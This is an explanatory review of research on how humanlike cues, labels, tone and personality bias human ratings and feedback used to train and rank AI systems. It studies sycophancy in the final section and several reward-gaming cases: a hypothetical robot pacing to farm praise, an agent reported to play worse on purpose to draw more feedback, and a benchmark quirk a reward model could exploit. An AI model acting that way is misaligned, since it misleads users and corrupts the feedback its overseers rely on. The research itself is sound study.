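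The experiment varied three cues independently. The chatbot was called either "Jamie", with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It explained its troubles either factually or with sadness and self-blame, and it either used emojis or didn't. Two coders rated the emotional support in each participant's replies from 1 to 9. A typical score was about 1.7 when the chatbot had none of the humanlike cues and 4.4 when it had all three. The lower score corresponds to ignoring the chatbot's feelings, and the higher one to mild sympathy, such as "That's okay, don't worry."

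This is a large effect on how people talk to a system after it fails, although part of it may be ordinary conversation, since a chatbot that says it is miserable invites comfort in a way that a list of faults does not. Emotional language also made people more willing to help the chatbot, for instance by correcting a wrong label, but this effect was much smaller (4.11 against 3.76 on a five-point scale, d of about 0.34). The human name and the emojis made no significant difference to willingness to help. The study measured only what participants said they would do, not how many labels they actually corrected.

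If a system learned from these conversations, a corrected label would be useful training data. But if it treated friendly replies as approval, comforting it with "don't worry" would reward its mistake.

### How a machine learns from reward

How much a biased trainer matters depends on what the machine does with the feedback. One well-studied method for learning from human feedback is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) explains how TAMER works and uses it to train a computer to play Tetris.

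A TAMER agent learns to predict its trainer's feedback. Its prediction is written Ĥ(s, a), where s is the situation and a is an action the agent could take. In Tetris, s is the arrangement of blocks on the board, and a is a position where the next piece could land. The agent works through the same steps for every piece:

1. It predicts the trainer's feedback for each possible position and picks the position with the highest prediction.
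2. The trainer presses one key for approval or another for disapproval, several times for emphasis. The total is the reward, r.
3. The agent moves its prediction for that choice closer to r. In the simplest case, the new prediction is Ĥ + α(r − Ĥ), where α is the learning rate.

Suppose the agent predicted a reward of 2, the trainer pressed the approval key four times, and α is 0.5. The new prediction is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2), or 3. The agent will now favour that choice more strongly on similar boards.

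Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent seeks only the highest immediate reward, not the most reward over time. The reasoning is that trainers already consider an action's consequences when they judge it. A person who sees a piece leave an awkward gap will disapprove straight away.

This difference matters if an appealing body draws extra praise. If a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a goal and −1 for each step away, a step forward and a step back cancel out. But if the robot looks like a puppy, the trainer might raise the praise to +1.5 and leave the punishment at −1, much as participants did with AIBO. Each pair of steps forward and back then earns +0.5, so a robot that maximises its total reward could earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal. A TAMER agent would still go forward, because +1.5 is higher than −1.

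*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier researchers had often observed this kind of loop when machines treated human feedback as an ordinary reward to maximise. The puppy example is hypothetical, but it shows how a bias that looks harmless could produce useless behaviour under one learning method and have no effect under another.

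In the version of TAMER that Li and colleagues used, the agent learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. So a trainer who feels sorry for the agent and lets a mistake pass only slows its learning, but one who presses the approval key to encourage it teaches it to repeat the mistake.

### When trainers see the learner's uncertainty

Li and colleagues tested whether trainers would do better if they could see more of the agent's state. They recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained an agent properly. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the agent's uncertainty about each move or the number of lines it had cleared in each game. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for a week.

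| Chart | Trainers | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Baseline | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times baseline | 645 |
| Performance | 16 | 1.7 times baseline | 1,242 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback. On average, agents learned better with the performance chart and worse with the uncertainty chart than with no chart, and Li and colleagues conclude that the charts caused these differences. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 for performance and 0.24 for uncertainty, even with one-sided tests). The firmer result is that nearly four times as much feedback brought no detectable improvement.

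The way Li and colleagues calculated uncertainty suggests why. For each board, the software found the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback and calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to those boards, starting with the nearest. The bar became shorter whenever the trainer gave feedback on a similar board, whether the feedback was right or wrong. Someone who wanted to relieve the agent's uncertainty could do it by pressing either key.

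Li and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation. They took the feedback from people who had seen no chart and added random approval or disapproval to some of the moves those people had left unjudged. When they did this for a quarter of those moves, the resulting agents played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. Careless extra feedback could therefore account for the lower score, but the simulation doesn't show that people actually gave it. It was also a poorer match for how the agents' uncertainty changed later in training.

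Among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they felt more pressure to help an agent that seemed lost. However, only about 13 people in that group completed the questionnaire, and Li and colleagues tested 24 correlations, so this one could easily be a fluke.

The chart had no face or voice, so a display of inner state can apparently draw more feedback with hardly any humanlike cues. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Knox and others in which an agent deliberately made worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback declined. People then gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor measure of whether a learner's manner helps people teach it.

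Trainers also change their feedback according to what they think the learner can perceive. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, train an agent to play a version of the video game Mario. They told some visitors that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses, although it used only the key presses. These visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier for software to tell afterwards whether they had approved or disapproved. Telling people that a machine can see them may therefore make their expressions both more exaggerated and easier to interpret.

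### The same step, rewarded and punished

TAMER is based on the assumption that feedback depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, participants gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included a mild electric shock and scolding at the negative end, and praise and treats at the positive end.

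The researchers programmed the dog's three journeys in advance. On the first two, it took one of three routes, depending on the group. On the third, it always took a safe but roundabout route. The table shows the average feedback for the first step of that third journey, which was the same step in every group.

| Route on the first two journeys | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares ("bad") | +9.8 |
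| Safe but roundabout ("alright") | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route ("good") | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had previously behaved badly, and to punish it otherwise. Feedback differed by about 1.2 standard deviations between the "bad" and "alright" groups. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour, so the same action can deserve reward early in training and punishment later.

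This breaks TAMER's assumption because the agent stores a single prediction for each action in each situation. As the dog improves, the trainer first praises and later punishes the same step. The agent cannot detect that the trainer's standards have risen, so it treats the step as a mistake and may return to a worse one.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with a real wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. The mild praise had worked as a punishment because it was less than the robot had predicted. In a made-up example, if the robot predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for moving, a reward of 1 for staying lowers the first prediction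 to 3 (with α at 0.5), and moving becomes the better choice.

Their alternative is a method called COACH. It treats feedback as a measure of "advantage", which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the roundabout route 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The roundabout route has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −4 for one that usually takes the shortest safe route. COACH makes an action more likely after any positive feedback and less likely after any negative feedback, so even mild praise can't discourage it.

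The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. COACH can therefore work on a real robot, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH was meant to be taught.

The feedback for the virtual dog doesn't fit the advantage formula perfectly either. A dog that takes the roundabout route for the third time is behaving as usual, so the advantage is zero and the feedback should be neutral. Instead, this dog got the most negative average feedback of all. People may have been punishing it for failing to improve. Given this feedback, COACH would make the dog less likely to take its safe route, even if it had not yet found a better one.

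Before training began, the researchers also told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. The difference in feedback could come from this label as well as from the dog's behaviour. Trainers can only estimate what a machine usually does, so anything that affects their estimate could change the reward they give for the same action. They might praise a childlike robot for a clumsy step that would disappoint them in an expert-looking one. Seeing a dog may also have encouraged people to reward each small improvement, as they would when training a pet. Repeating the experiment with a plain moving dot, and without the labels, would show how much of the pattern depends on the dog.

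## Does the same output get a different rating under another voice, gender or label?

In the virtual dog experiment, the label ("bad", "alright" or "good") changed together with the dog's record, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. Other researchers have changed only the apparent source of a chatbot's answer, a manager's decision, a short story or a counselling conversation. Most of the effects are small, and a label that lowers ratings in one task can raise them in another.

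### Hearing an answer as well as reading it

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a chatbot. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The wording of the answers was the same for everyone except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

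People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, but only by about 0.7 points on a scale that runs to 25 (d ≈ 0.17). The voice did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The effect on accuracy ratings may also be small, because 2,165 people each rated 20 answers, and with more than 43,000 ratings even a slight difference can be statistically significant.

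The word "I" had no consistent effect. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues emphasise the medication result, but the opposite result for careers is just as significant. There were only four questions per topic on average, so the pattern could come from quirks of those particular answers.

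Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report the same pattern among 1,530 adults. Accuracy ratings were higher with the voice, and using "I" had no general effect. Generation Z gave the system lower ratings than older people did, but the voice affected all generations similarly. The oldest members of Generation Z in the study were 26. That generation is usually defined as people born from 1997 onwards, which dates the data to about 2023. The two papers may therefore share participants, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

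A voice could matter more when there is no text to look at. The University of Tübingen describes an experiment that gave people health information containing contradictions. One passage, for example, listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80 percent of patients don't have them. People noticed such contradictions less often when they heard the information than when they read it. One explanation is that a humanlike voice leads listeners to assume, as they would in conversation, that the speaker is telling the truth. Another is that listeners can't go back to a suspicious sentence. The second explanation doesn't fit Cohn's results well, because those participants could see the text and still gave higher accuracy ratings.

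People's general opinion of a source can also differ from their judgment of what it tells them. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants received the same information as a voice assistant's reply, a ChatGPT-style conversation or a static encyclopedia page. They found it least credible on the encyclopedia page, but when asked about the three kinds of source in general, they rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy. They only watched or listened to what they thought was another person's session. The researchers expect the conversational format to have a stronger effect on people who ask their own questions, but they did not test this.

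Accent can matter as well. *Finding A Voice* (2025) compared chatbots using African American English with chatbots using standard American English. The African American English version did no better in writing, even among people who speak the dialect, but users preferred an African American voice in speech. The written comparison is a looser test of identity than Cohn's, because changing the dialect also changes the words.

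### Male and female managers

The idea that people apply gender stereotypes to machines goes back to an experiment with 40 people by Nass, Moon and Green (1997). The researchers removed every sign of gender from a computer except its voice, and found stereotyped responses for all three stereotypes they tested. They had not pretended that a person was speaking. As with the politeness experiments, an effect has to look large to be significant in a sample this small.

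More recent experiments have studied AI systems that judge people's work. In Cui and Yasseri's *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), 556 people worked online in teams of three to identify a robber among five cartoon suspects. A manager then appeared to choose the best player, who received an extra £0.50, but the choice was random. The experiment described the manager as either a human or an AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender.

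Participants had no strong preference for any type of manager at the start. Afterwards, winners were more positive about male managers, whether human or AI, and losers were harsher on female managers, especially female AI managers. The study is small for such detailed comparisons. Only one player in three won, there were six types of manager, and Cui and Yasseri analysed men and women separately, which left about 15 winners of each sex for each type of manager.

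In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) repeated the game with 2,505 people, using only AI managers. In one experiment, participants read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager". It also portrayed the manager as either a confident problem-solver or someone who sometimes struggled with complex problems and tended to give in to opposition. After the award, participants rated the manager's fairness, competence, trustworthiness and leadership, and how much they would like it as a teammate or want to work with it.

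In the other experiment, participants saw a face and no description. To create the faces, the researchers had 152 people repeatedly choose which of two distorted versions of the same face looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. Averaging their choices produced a composite face for each combination of gender and competence. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

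| | Manager described in words | Manager shown as a face |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,157 | 1,348 |
| Winning or losing, on trust | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Gender, on trust | Not significant | 0.6% |
| Gender, on perceived competence | Not significant | 0.9% |
| Competence cue, on perceived competence | 0.6% | 0.3% |

When participants only read about the manager, its gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. When the managers had faces, participants rated feminine-looking ones as more trustworthy and more competent than masculine-looking ones, whereas the earlier study found that people treated female AI managers more harshly. In both experiments, participants rated the manager more highly if it had chosen them for the award, even though it chose at random, and this affected ratings far more than anything about the manager did.

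The feminine-looking managers got higher ratings mainly when they delivered good news. Among winners, the manager's apparent gender explained about 2 percent of the variation in both trust and perceived competence. Among losers, it explained 0.1 percent for trust and 0.6 percent for competence, and neither result was significant. This difference between winners and losers is uncertain, because the competence result among losers only just missed significance (p = 0.056) and a direct test of whether the effect of gender depended on the news was not significant.

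Han and colleagues also broke the random assignment when they grouped the faces. Participants disagreed about which ones looked feminine, so the researchers classified each manager by how each participant saw it. Participants gave their opinion of the face at the end of the experiment, after hearing whether they had won, so people who already liked a manager may have been more likely to call it feminine.

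Han and colleagues conclude that a face draws attention away from information about competence. But the participants who saw faces never received the written description, only a competent-looking or less competent-looking face, which is a much vaguer cue than a sentence about solving problems. To test the conclusion, the researchers would have to show some people the description alone and others the same description with a face.

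The written description mainly affected losers, who rated the manager higher on all six measures if they had read that it was competent. Winners hardly responded to it, perhaps because people look for reasons to doubt a decision only when it goes against them.

A character's apparent occupation can change how competent people think it is. In Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues' *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (2025), 47 people met six on-screen characters, each of which read out five questions from a health survey. The two dressed as doctors averaged 3.94 and 3.87 out of 5 for competence, while a man in casual clothes got 3.13. Gender alone made no significant difference. Reading questions aloud takes no medical skill, so the doctors' higher ratings must have reflected the costume or the "Dr." in front of their names.

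### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

The AI label usually lowers ratings of creative writing. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 participants. Participants read a poem or story, usually one that ChatGPT had written, and were told that its author was either an AI or a person. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent.

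A 6.2 percent penalty for AI authorship is small, but it could decide a close contest. Suppose readers who don't know who wrote two stories would rate one 5.2 out of 7 and the other 5.0. If they learn that an AI wrote the first, the penalty lowers its rating to about 4.9, below the second.

Raj and colleagues spent most of the series looking for conditions that would shrink the penalty, and found none that did so reliably. In one experiment it was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but they did not find this difference again when they repeated the comparison. The penalty did not change significantly when people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, or when the story was presented as a collaboration. Readers penalised a person who had used AI about as much as an AI working alone.

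Giving the AI a persona did not significantly reduce the penalty either. In five experiments, the researchers described both the AI and the human author in humanising terms, for example with a name and a gender, and in some experiments they added a picture. The penalty grew significantly in one experiment and did not change significantly in the other four. Because the human author also had a persona, giving one only to the AI might still raise ratings of its story.

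Everyone in a comparison read the same texts, so poor writing can't explain the penalty. The penalty also appeared with five prize-winning stories by human authors. Readers who thought an AI had written the stories rated them 0.39 points lower, and so did readers who thought a person had written them with AI.

Lower ratings may not always change what people do. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues offered participants another piece to read if they gave up a 10-cent bonus, and the label had no significant effect on how many accepted. But the label had no significant overall effect on the story's appeal in that experiment either, so this was a weak test of whether people act on lower ratings.

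The researchers favor authenticity as the explanation. Readers saw the supposedly AI-written work as less authentic, and the penalty was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this. As with perceived humanlikeness and trust, the adjustment can't prove the cause, because someone who dislikes a story for another reason may also call it inauthentic.

Single experiments can easily miss an effect this small. An early paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on evaluations of creative or descriptive content. Even in the later series, the main analysis of one experiment with 2,755 people found a significant penalty for enjoyment but not for creativity or quality.

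*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality ratings of both argumentative essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated new content. Ratings of the same piece often varied more after disclosure, which suggests that people disagree about how much the use of AI should count. Two small panels of judges could therefore rank the same labelled work quite differently.

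In other tasks, the AI label helps. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes a study in which people rated a word puzzle game more highly when they thought an AI was adjusting its difficulty, although no AI was involved. Thomas Kosch, who studies how people interact with AI, told Axios that people also take more risks when they believe an AI is supporting them, which would mean the label can affect behavior as well as ratings.

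### Descriptions given beforehand

A description can also include a system's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot cared about their wellbeing, would try to manipulate them or had no motives. The participants then talked to the chatbot and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend.

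About half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The rest used a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Description | GPT-3 trustworthy | GPT-3 gives effective advice | ELIZA trustworthy | ELIZA gives effective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 | 1.26 |
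| No motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 | 1.24 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 | 1.09 |

People trusted the GPT-3 chatbot much more when it was described as caring than when it was described as manipulative (d of about 0.8). The caring description also made its advice seem more effective. This is assimilation, which also appeared when a metaphor led people to expect a warm travel assistant. However, ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness did not differ significantly between the groups.

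The descriptions did not significantly change participants' trust in ELIZA or their ratings of its advice. Participants could see that it repeated itself and often made no sense, and being told that it cared about them did not make up for that. A description may have more influence when the output is good enough to be open to interpretation.

People were also less likely to believe a negative description of the chatbot than a positive one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 percent of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44 percent of those told it was manipulative did. Axios puts the second figure at 24 percent. By either figure, most people told the chatbot was manipulative rejected that description after using it.

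Unlike readers of a fixed story, these participants did not all judge the same output, because each person's messages influenced the chatbot's replies. A suspicious user could therefore have had a worse conversation. MIT News reports a feedback loop in which conversations became more positive if users thought the chatbot cared and more negative if they thought it was manipulative.

The data from Pataranutaporn and colleagues support the negative half of that loop better than the positive. Users who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative became more negative as they talked, and so did its replies. Users who thought it was caring did not become more positive, though its replies to them may have become slightly more so. The researchers grouped these conversations by what people ended up believing, so a conversation that was already going badly could have caused the suspicion.

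Humanlike wording in a description seems to matter much less than a claim about motives. In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version referred to how language models "think", for instance, and the other to the mechanisms behind them. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles about the dangers of AI.

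Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. They compared the two wordings using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The evidence favoured no difference between the wordings for 12 opinions and was inconclusive for the other. Hou and colleagues report that *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) also found no effect on trust when it tested humanlike wording in product descriptions.

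The articles about danger did make readers see AI's effect on society as less positive, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had shifted than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, but this result is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The study measured opinions about AI in general, so it does not directly show how wording would affect ratings of a particular answer. Still, it suggests that what a description claims influences people much more than whether it uses words like "think".

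### Why the direction depends on the task

The results may be mixed because a label changes the standard people apply. A reader may want a poem to express something its author felt, and the AI label suggests that nobody felt anything. A player wants a puzzle to be neither too easy nor too hard, and adjusting the difficulty seems a task suited to a computer. The AI label would then lower the poem's rating and raise the puzzle's. A doctor's coat helps a character that asks about health, but it might not help one that recommends films.

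Like the similar explanation for the drone results, this one came after the evidence, and the studies differ in much more than the task. Raj and colleagues came closest to testing it. They asked some of 3,590 readers to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. If the penalty depended only on the standard readers were using, it should have been smaller when they judged coherence, but it did not change significantly. Perhaps readers want a story to be authentic whatever their instructions, in which case researchers would need to test the explanation by putting the same label on different kinds of work, such as a poem and a set of directions.

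None of these experiments shows whether a label makes people worse at telling good work from bad. Telling people that an AI wrote a set of essays might lower every score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged, or it might lead them to skim and miss which essays are better.

Whether the penalty is a bias depends on what the rating is for. Someone choosing a poem for a funeral may reasonably care whether a person wrote it, and the label gives them information they can't get from the words. Someone judging whether a story is coherent has all the evidence on the page, so learning that an AI wrote it is no reason to lower the score.

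## How do tone and personality affect the ratings used to compare and train chatbots?

Even when developers hide a chatbot's name from the people who rate it, raters can still see how long an answer is, whether it sounds cheerful and whether it takes their side. If they favour a particular manner, that preference can affect both the public rankings and the training that rely on their ratings.

A chatbot's manner, such as its warmth, confidence, formatting and personality, is separate from whether it agrees with the user, so a warm chatbot can still tell people they are wrong. Studies of sycophancy often change manner and agreement together, which makes it hard to tell which one raters liked.

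### From votes to scores

The best-known public source of preference ratings is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one.

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between strengths. With a term for style, the model is

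P(A preferred) = σ(θA − θB + β(zA − zB))

Here θA and θB measure the quality of the two chatbots, zA and zB are the amounts of some style feature, such as warmth, in their answers, and β is how strongly raters favour that feature. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability, which is 50 percent when x is zero.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are equally good, β is 0.5, and A's answers have one more unit of the favoured style. A then wins σ(0.5), or about 62 percent, of comparisons. Leaderboards often report strength in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so A's style adds about 87 points to its score.

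If chatbot A's quality is 0.3 lower than chatbot B's, A should win only 43 percent of comparisons. A style advantage of 0.5 raises its win rate to σ(−0.3 + 0.5), or about 55 percent, so the worse chatbot ranks higher.

A large β doesn't by itself show bias, because a style feature such as clear headings can make an answer more useful. If two chatbots have the same style, the style term is zero, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

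For training, developers often use the votes to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a reward, r, and learns by reducing

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the answer people chose gets a much higher reward than the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but without a separate term for style. In the example above, an accurate reward model would learn r = θ + 0.5z, so one more unit of style would raise the reward as much as an improvement of 0.5 in quality. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. How much this training changes a chatbot's presentation is a separate question.

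### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated β from real votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. The analysis covered each answer's length and its number of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS measured differences relative to the size of the answers, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. It then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

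Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). An answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would beat an equally good answer about 56 percent of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. One unit of any formatting feature was worth at most about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

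Adjusting for all four features left the top two chatbots in place but moved some others a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These figures come from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that varied style at random. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning. Some of the 0.249 length coefficient may therefore reflect better answers, in which case the adjusted ranking underrates thorough chatbots.

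Arena later added emojis and tone to the analysis, using an AI model to sort replies into five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and beat negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

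The win rates exaggerate the effect of tone if the more cheerful chatbots were also more capable. Arena still found a strong advantage for a positive tone in a regression that controlled for each chatbot's overall strength. But tone could also depend on the quality of the individual answer, since a chatbot may sound upbeat when it has solved the user's problem and flat when it is refusing to help.

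### Do people prefer text that sounds human?

Often they don't, according to Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*. Their measure of humanlike tone, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" and how likely it is to follow "it said":

HumT = ln [P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text)]

In five collections of preference data, including votes from Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred were 1 to 4 percent less humanlike on average than the ones they rejected. On the scale used to measure how humanlike text is, a greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. The gap was largest in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries and many questions about contested values. When replying to greetings, however, more humanlike answers seemed to be preferred, although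 the difference was not significant.

Gaps this small could easily have other causes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply begins "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one goes straight to a method. The user may have wanted the method without minding the friendliness. Texts with high HumT scores also tended to have fewer words, and Arena's voters favour longer answers.

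Cheng and colleagues tested the preference more directly by training a version of the language model Llama 3 to sound less human. People compared its answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. They preferred the less humanlike version for 40 percent of the prompts and the original for 36 percent, not a significant difference. Some described the original as friendly and engaging, while others found it too friendly or disliked an AI apologizing. Even this comparison did not isolate tone, because the new model had learned from answers that people preferred and may have improved in other ways.

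An automatic test can also favour a particular writing style by accident. RewardBench tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. In one of its maths sets, the word "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A reward model could do well on that set by penalising the word "I", without checking the maths.

The HumT study doesn't necessarily contradict Arena's finding about tone. HumT scores correlated at only 0.45 with a similar measure of warmth, so a text can be enthusiastic without sounding much like a particular person talking. The votes also came from different periods, since the HumT study used Arena data from 2023 and the tone analysis covered chatbots from 2025.

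### How much personality?

Personality can affect ratings even when people have a practical task to finish. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) gave 150 people up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Fifty people used each of three versions, in which the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) were all low, all medium or all high. The table shows four of the six average ratings.

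| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to adopt, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |

The medium version did significantly better than the low one on all six ratings, but it beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability. Rahman and Desai conclude that too much personality is as unwelcome as too little. Their results support only part of this, because an assistant that is low on every trait is careless, unfriendly and anxious rather than neutral. Its poor ratings don't show that people would dislike a neutral one.

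People thought the medium version was more intelligent, but they did not get more done with it. Forty-one of its users finished all seven planning steps, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one. Those differences could be due to chance, and finishing an itinerary doesn't make it a good one. Still, these figures are no evidence that the medium version was rated higher because it was more useful.

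Rahman and Desai also found that people gave higher ratings when the assistant's personality was closer to their own, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But most participants were closest to the medium version, which people liked best anyway. After Rahman and Desai adjusted for which version people had used, similarity explained only another 2.5 percent of the variation in trust and made no significant difference to the other reported ratings.

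### A chatbot like oneself

UX Magazine reports that 64 percent of people preferred a chatbot that mirrored their own personality. The figure comes from *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026). In the relevant experiment, 100 people completed a personality questionnaire and then had a 24-turn conversation with each of two versions of GPT-4.1, one imitating their own scores and the other imitating the exact opposite. They then rated six statements about each chatbot, such as "I enjoyed our conversation".

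Participants felt closer to the chatbot that mirrored them (d = 0.57). Because the study had only 100 participants, the 64 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It also reflects how connected participants felt, not which chatbot they thought gave better answers. Two of the six statements were about whether the chatbot seemed similar to the participant or different, which favors a chatbot built to be similar.

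Participants may also have preferred the chatbot that mirrored their personality because it was more pleasant. If most people describe themselves as agreeable, a chatbot with the opposite personality will usually be disagreeable. The mirroring chatbot wrote many more positive messages than its opposite (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones. More agreeable participants also preferred the mirroring chatbot more strongly, as one would expect if everyone simply liked the nicer chatbot.

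Two earlier experiments in the paper give better evidence that similarity matters, because everyone in each experiment met the same two personalities. In one, people generally felt closer to a calm version of GPT-4 than to an anxious one, but the anxious version appealed more to people who were anxious themselves (a correlation of 0.30). In the other, extroverts felt closer to an extroverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts showed no particular preference for an introverted one. Similarity seems to have a modest effect for some traits, at least on how close people feel to a chatbot.

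UX Magazine also infers that telling people they are talking to an AI does little to change how they respond. These experiments can't show that, because the researchers told every participant. The magazine discloses that OneReach.ai, whose software ran the conversations, partly funded the research, and that one of the paper's authors is a scientific adviser to the company.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

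*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that agreed with them. In one, 804 people imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read an AI's opinion of who was wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The sycophantic version took the participant's side, and the other version said the participant was in the wrong.

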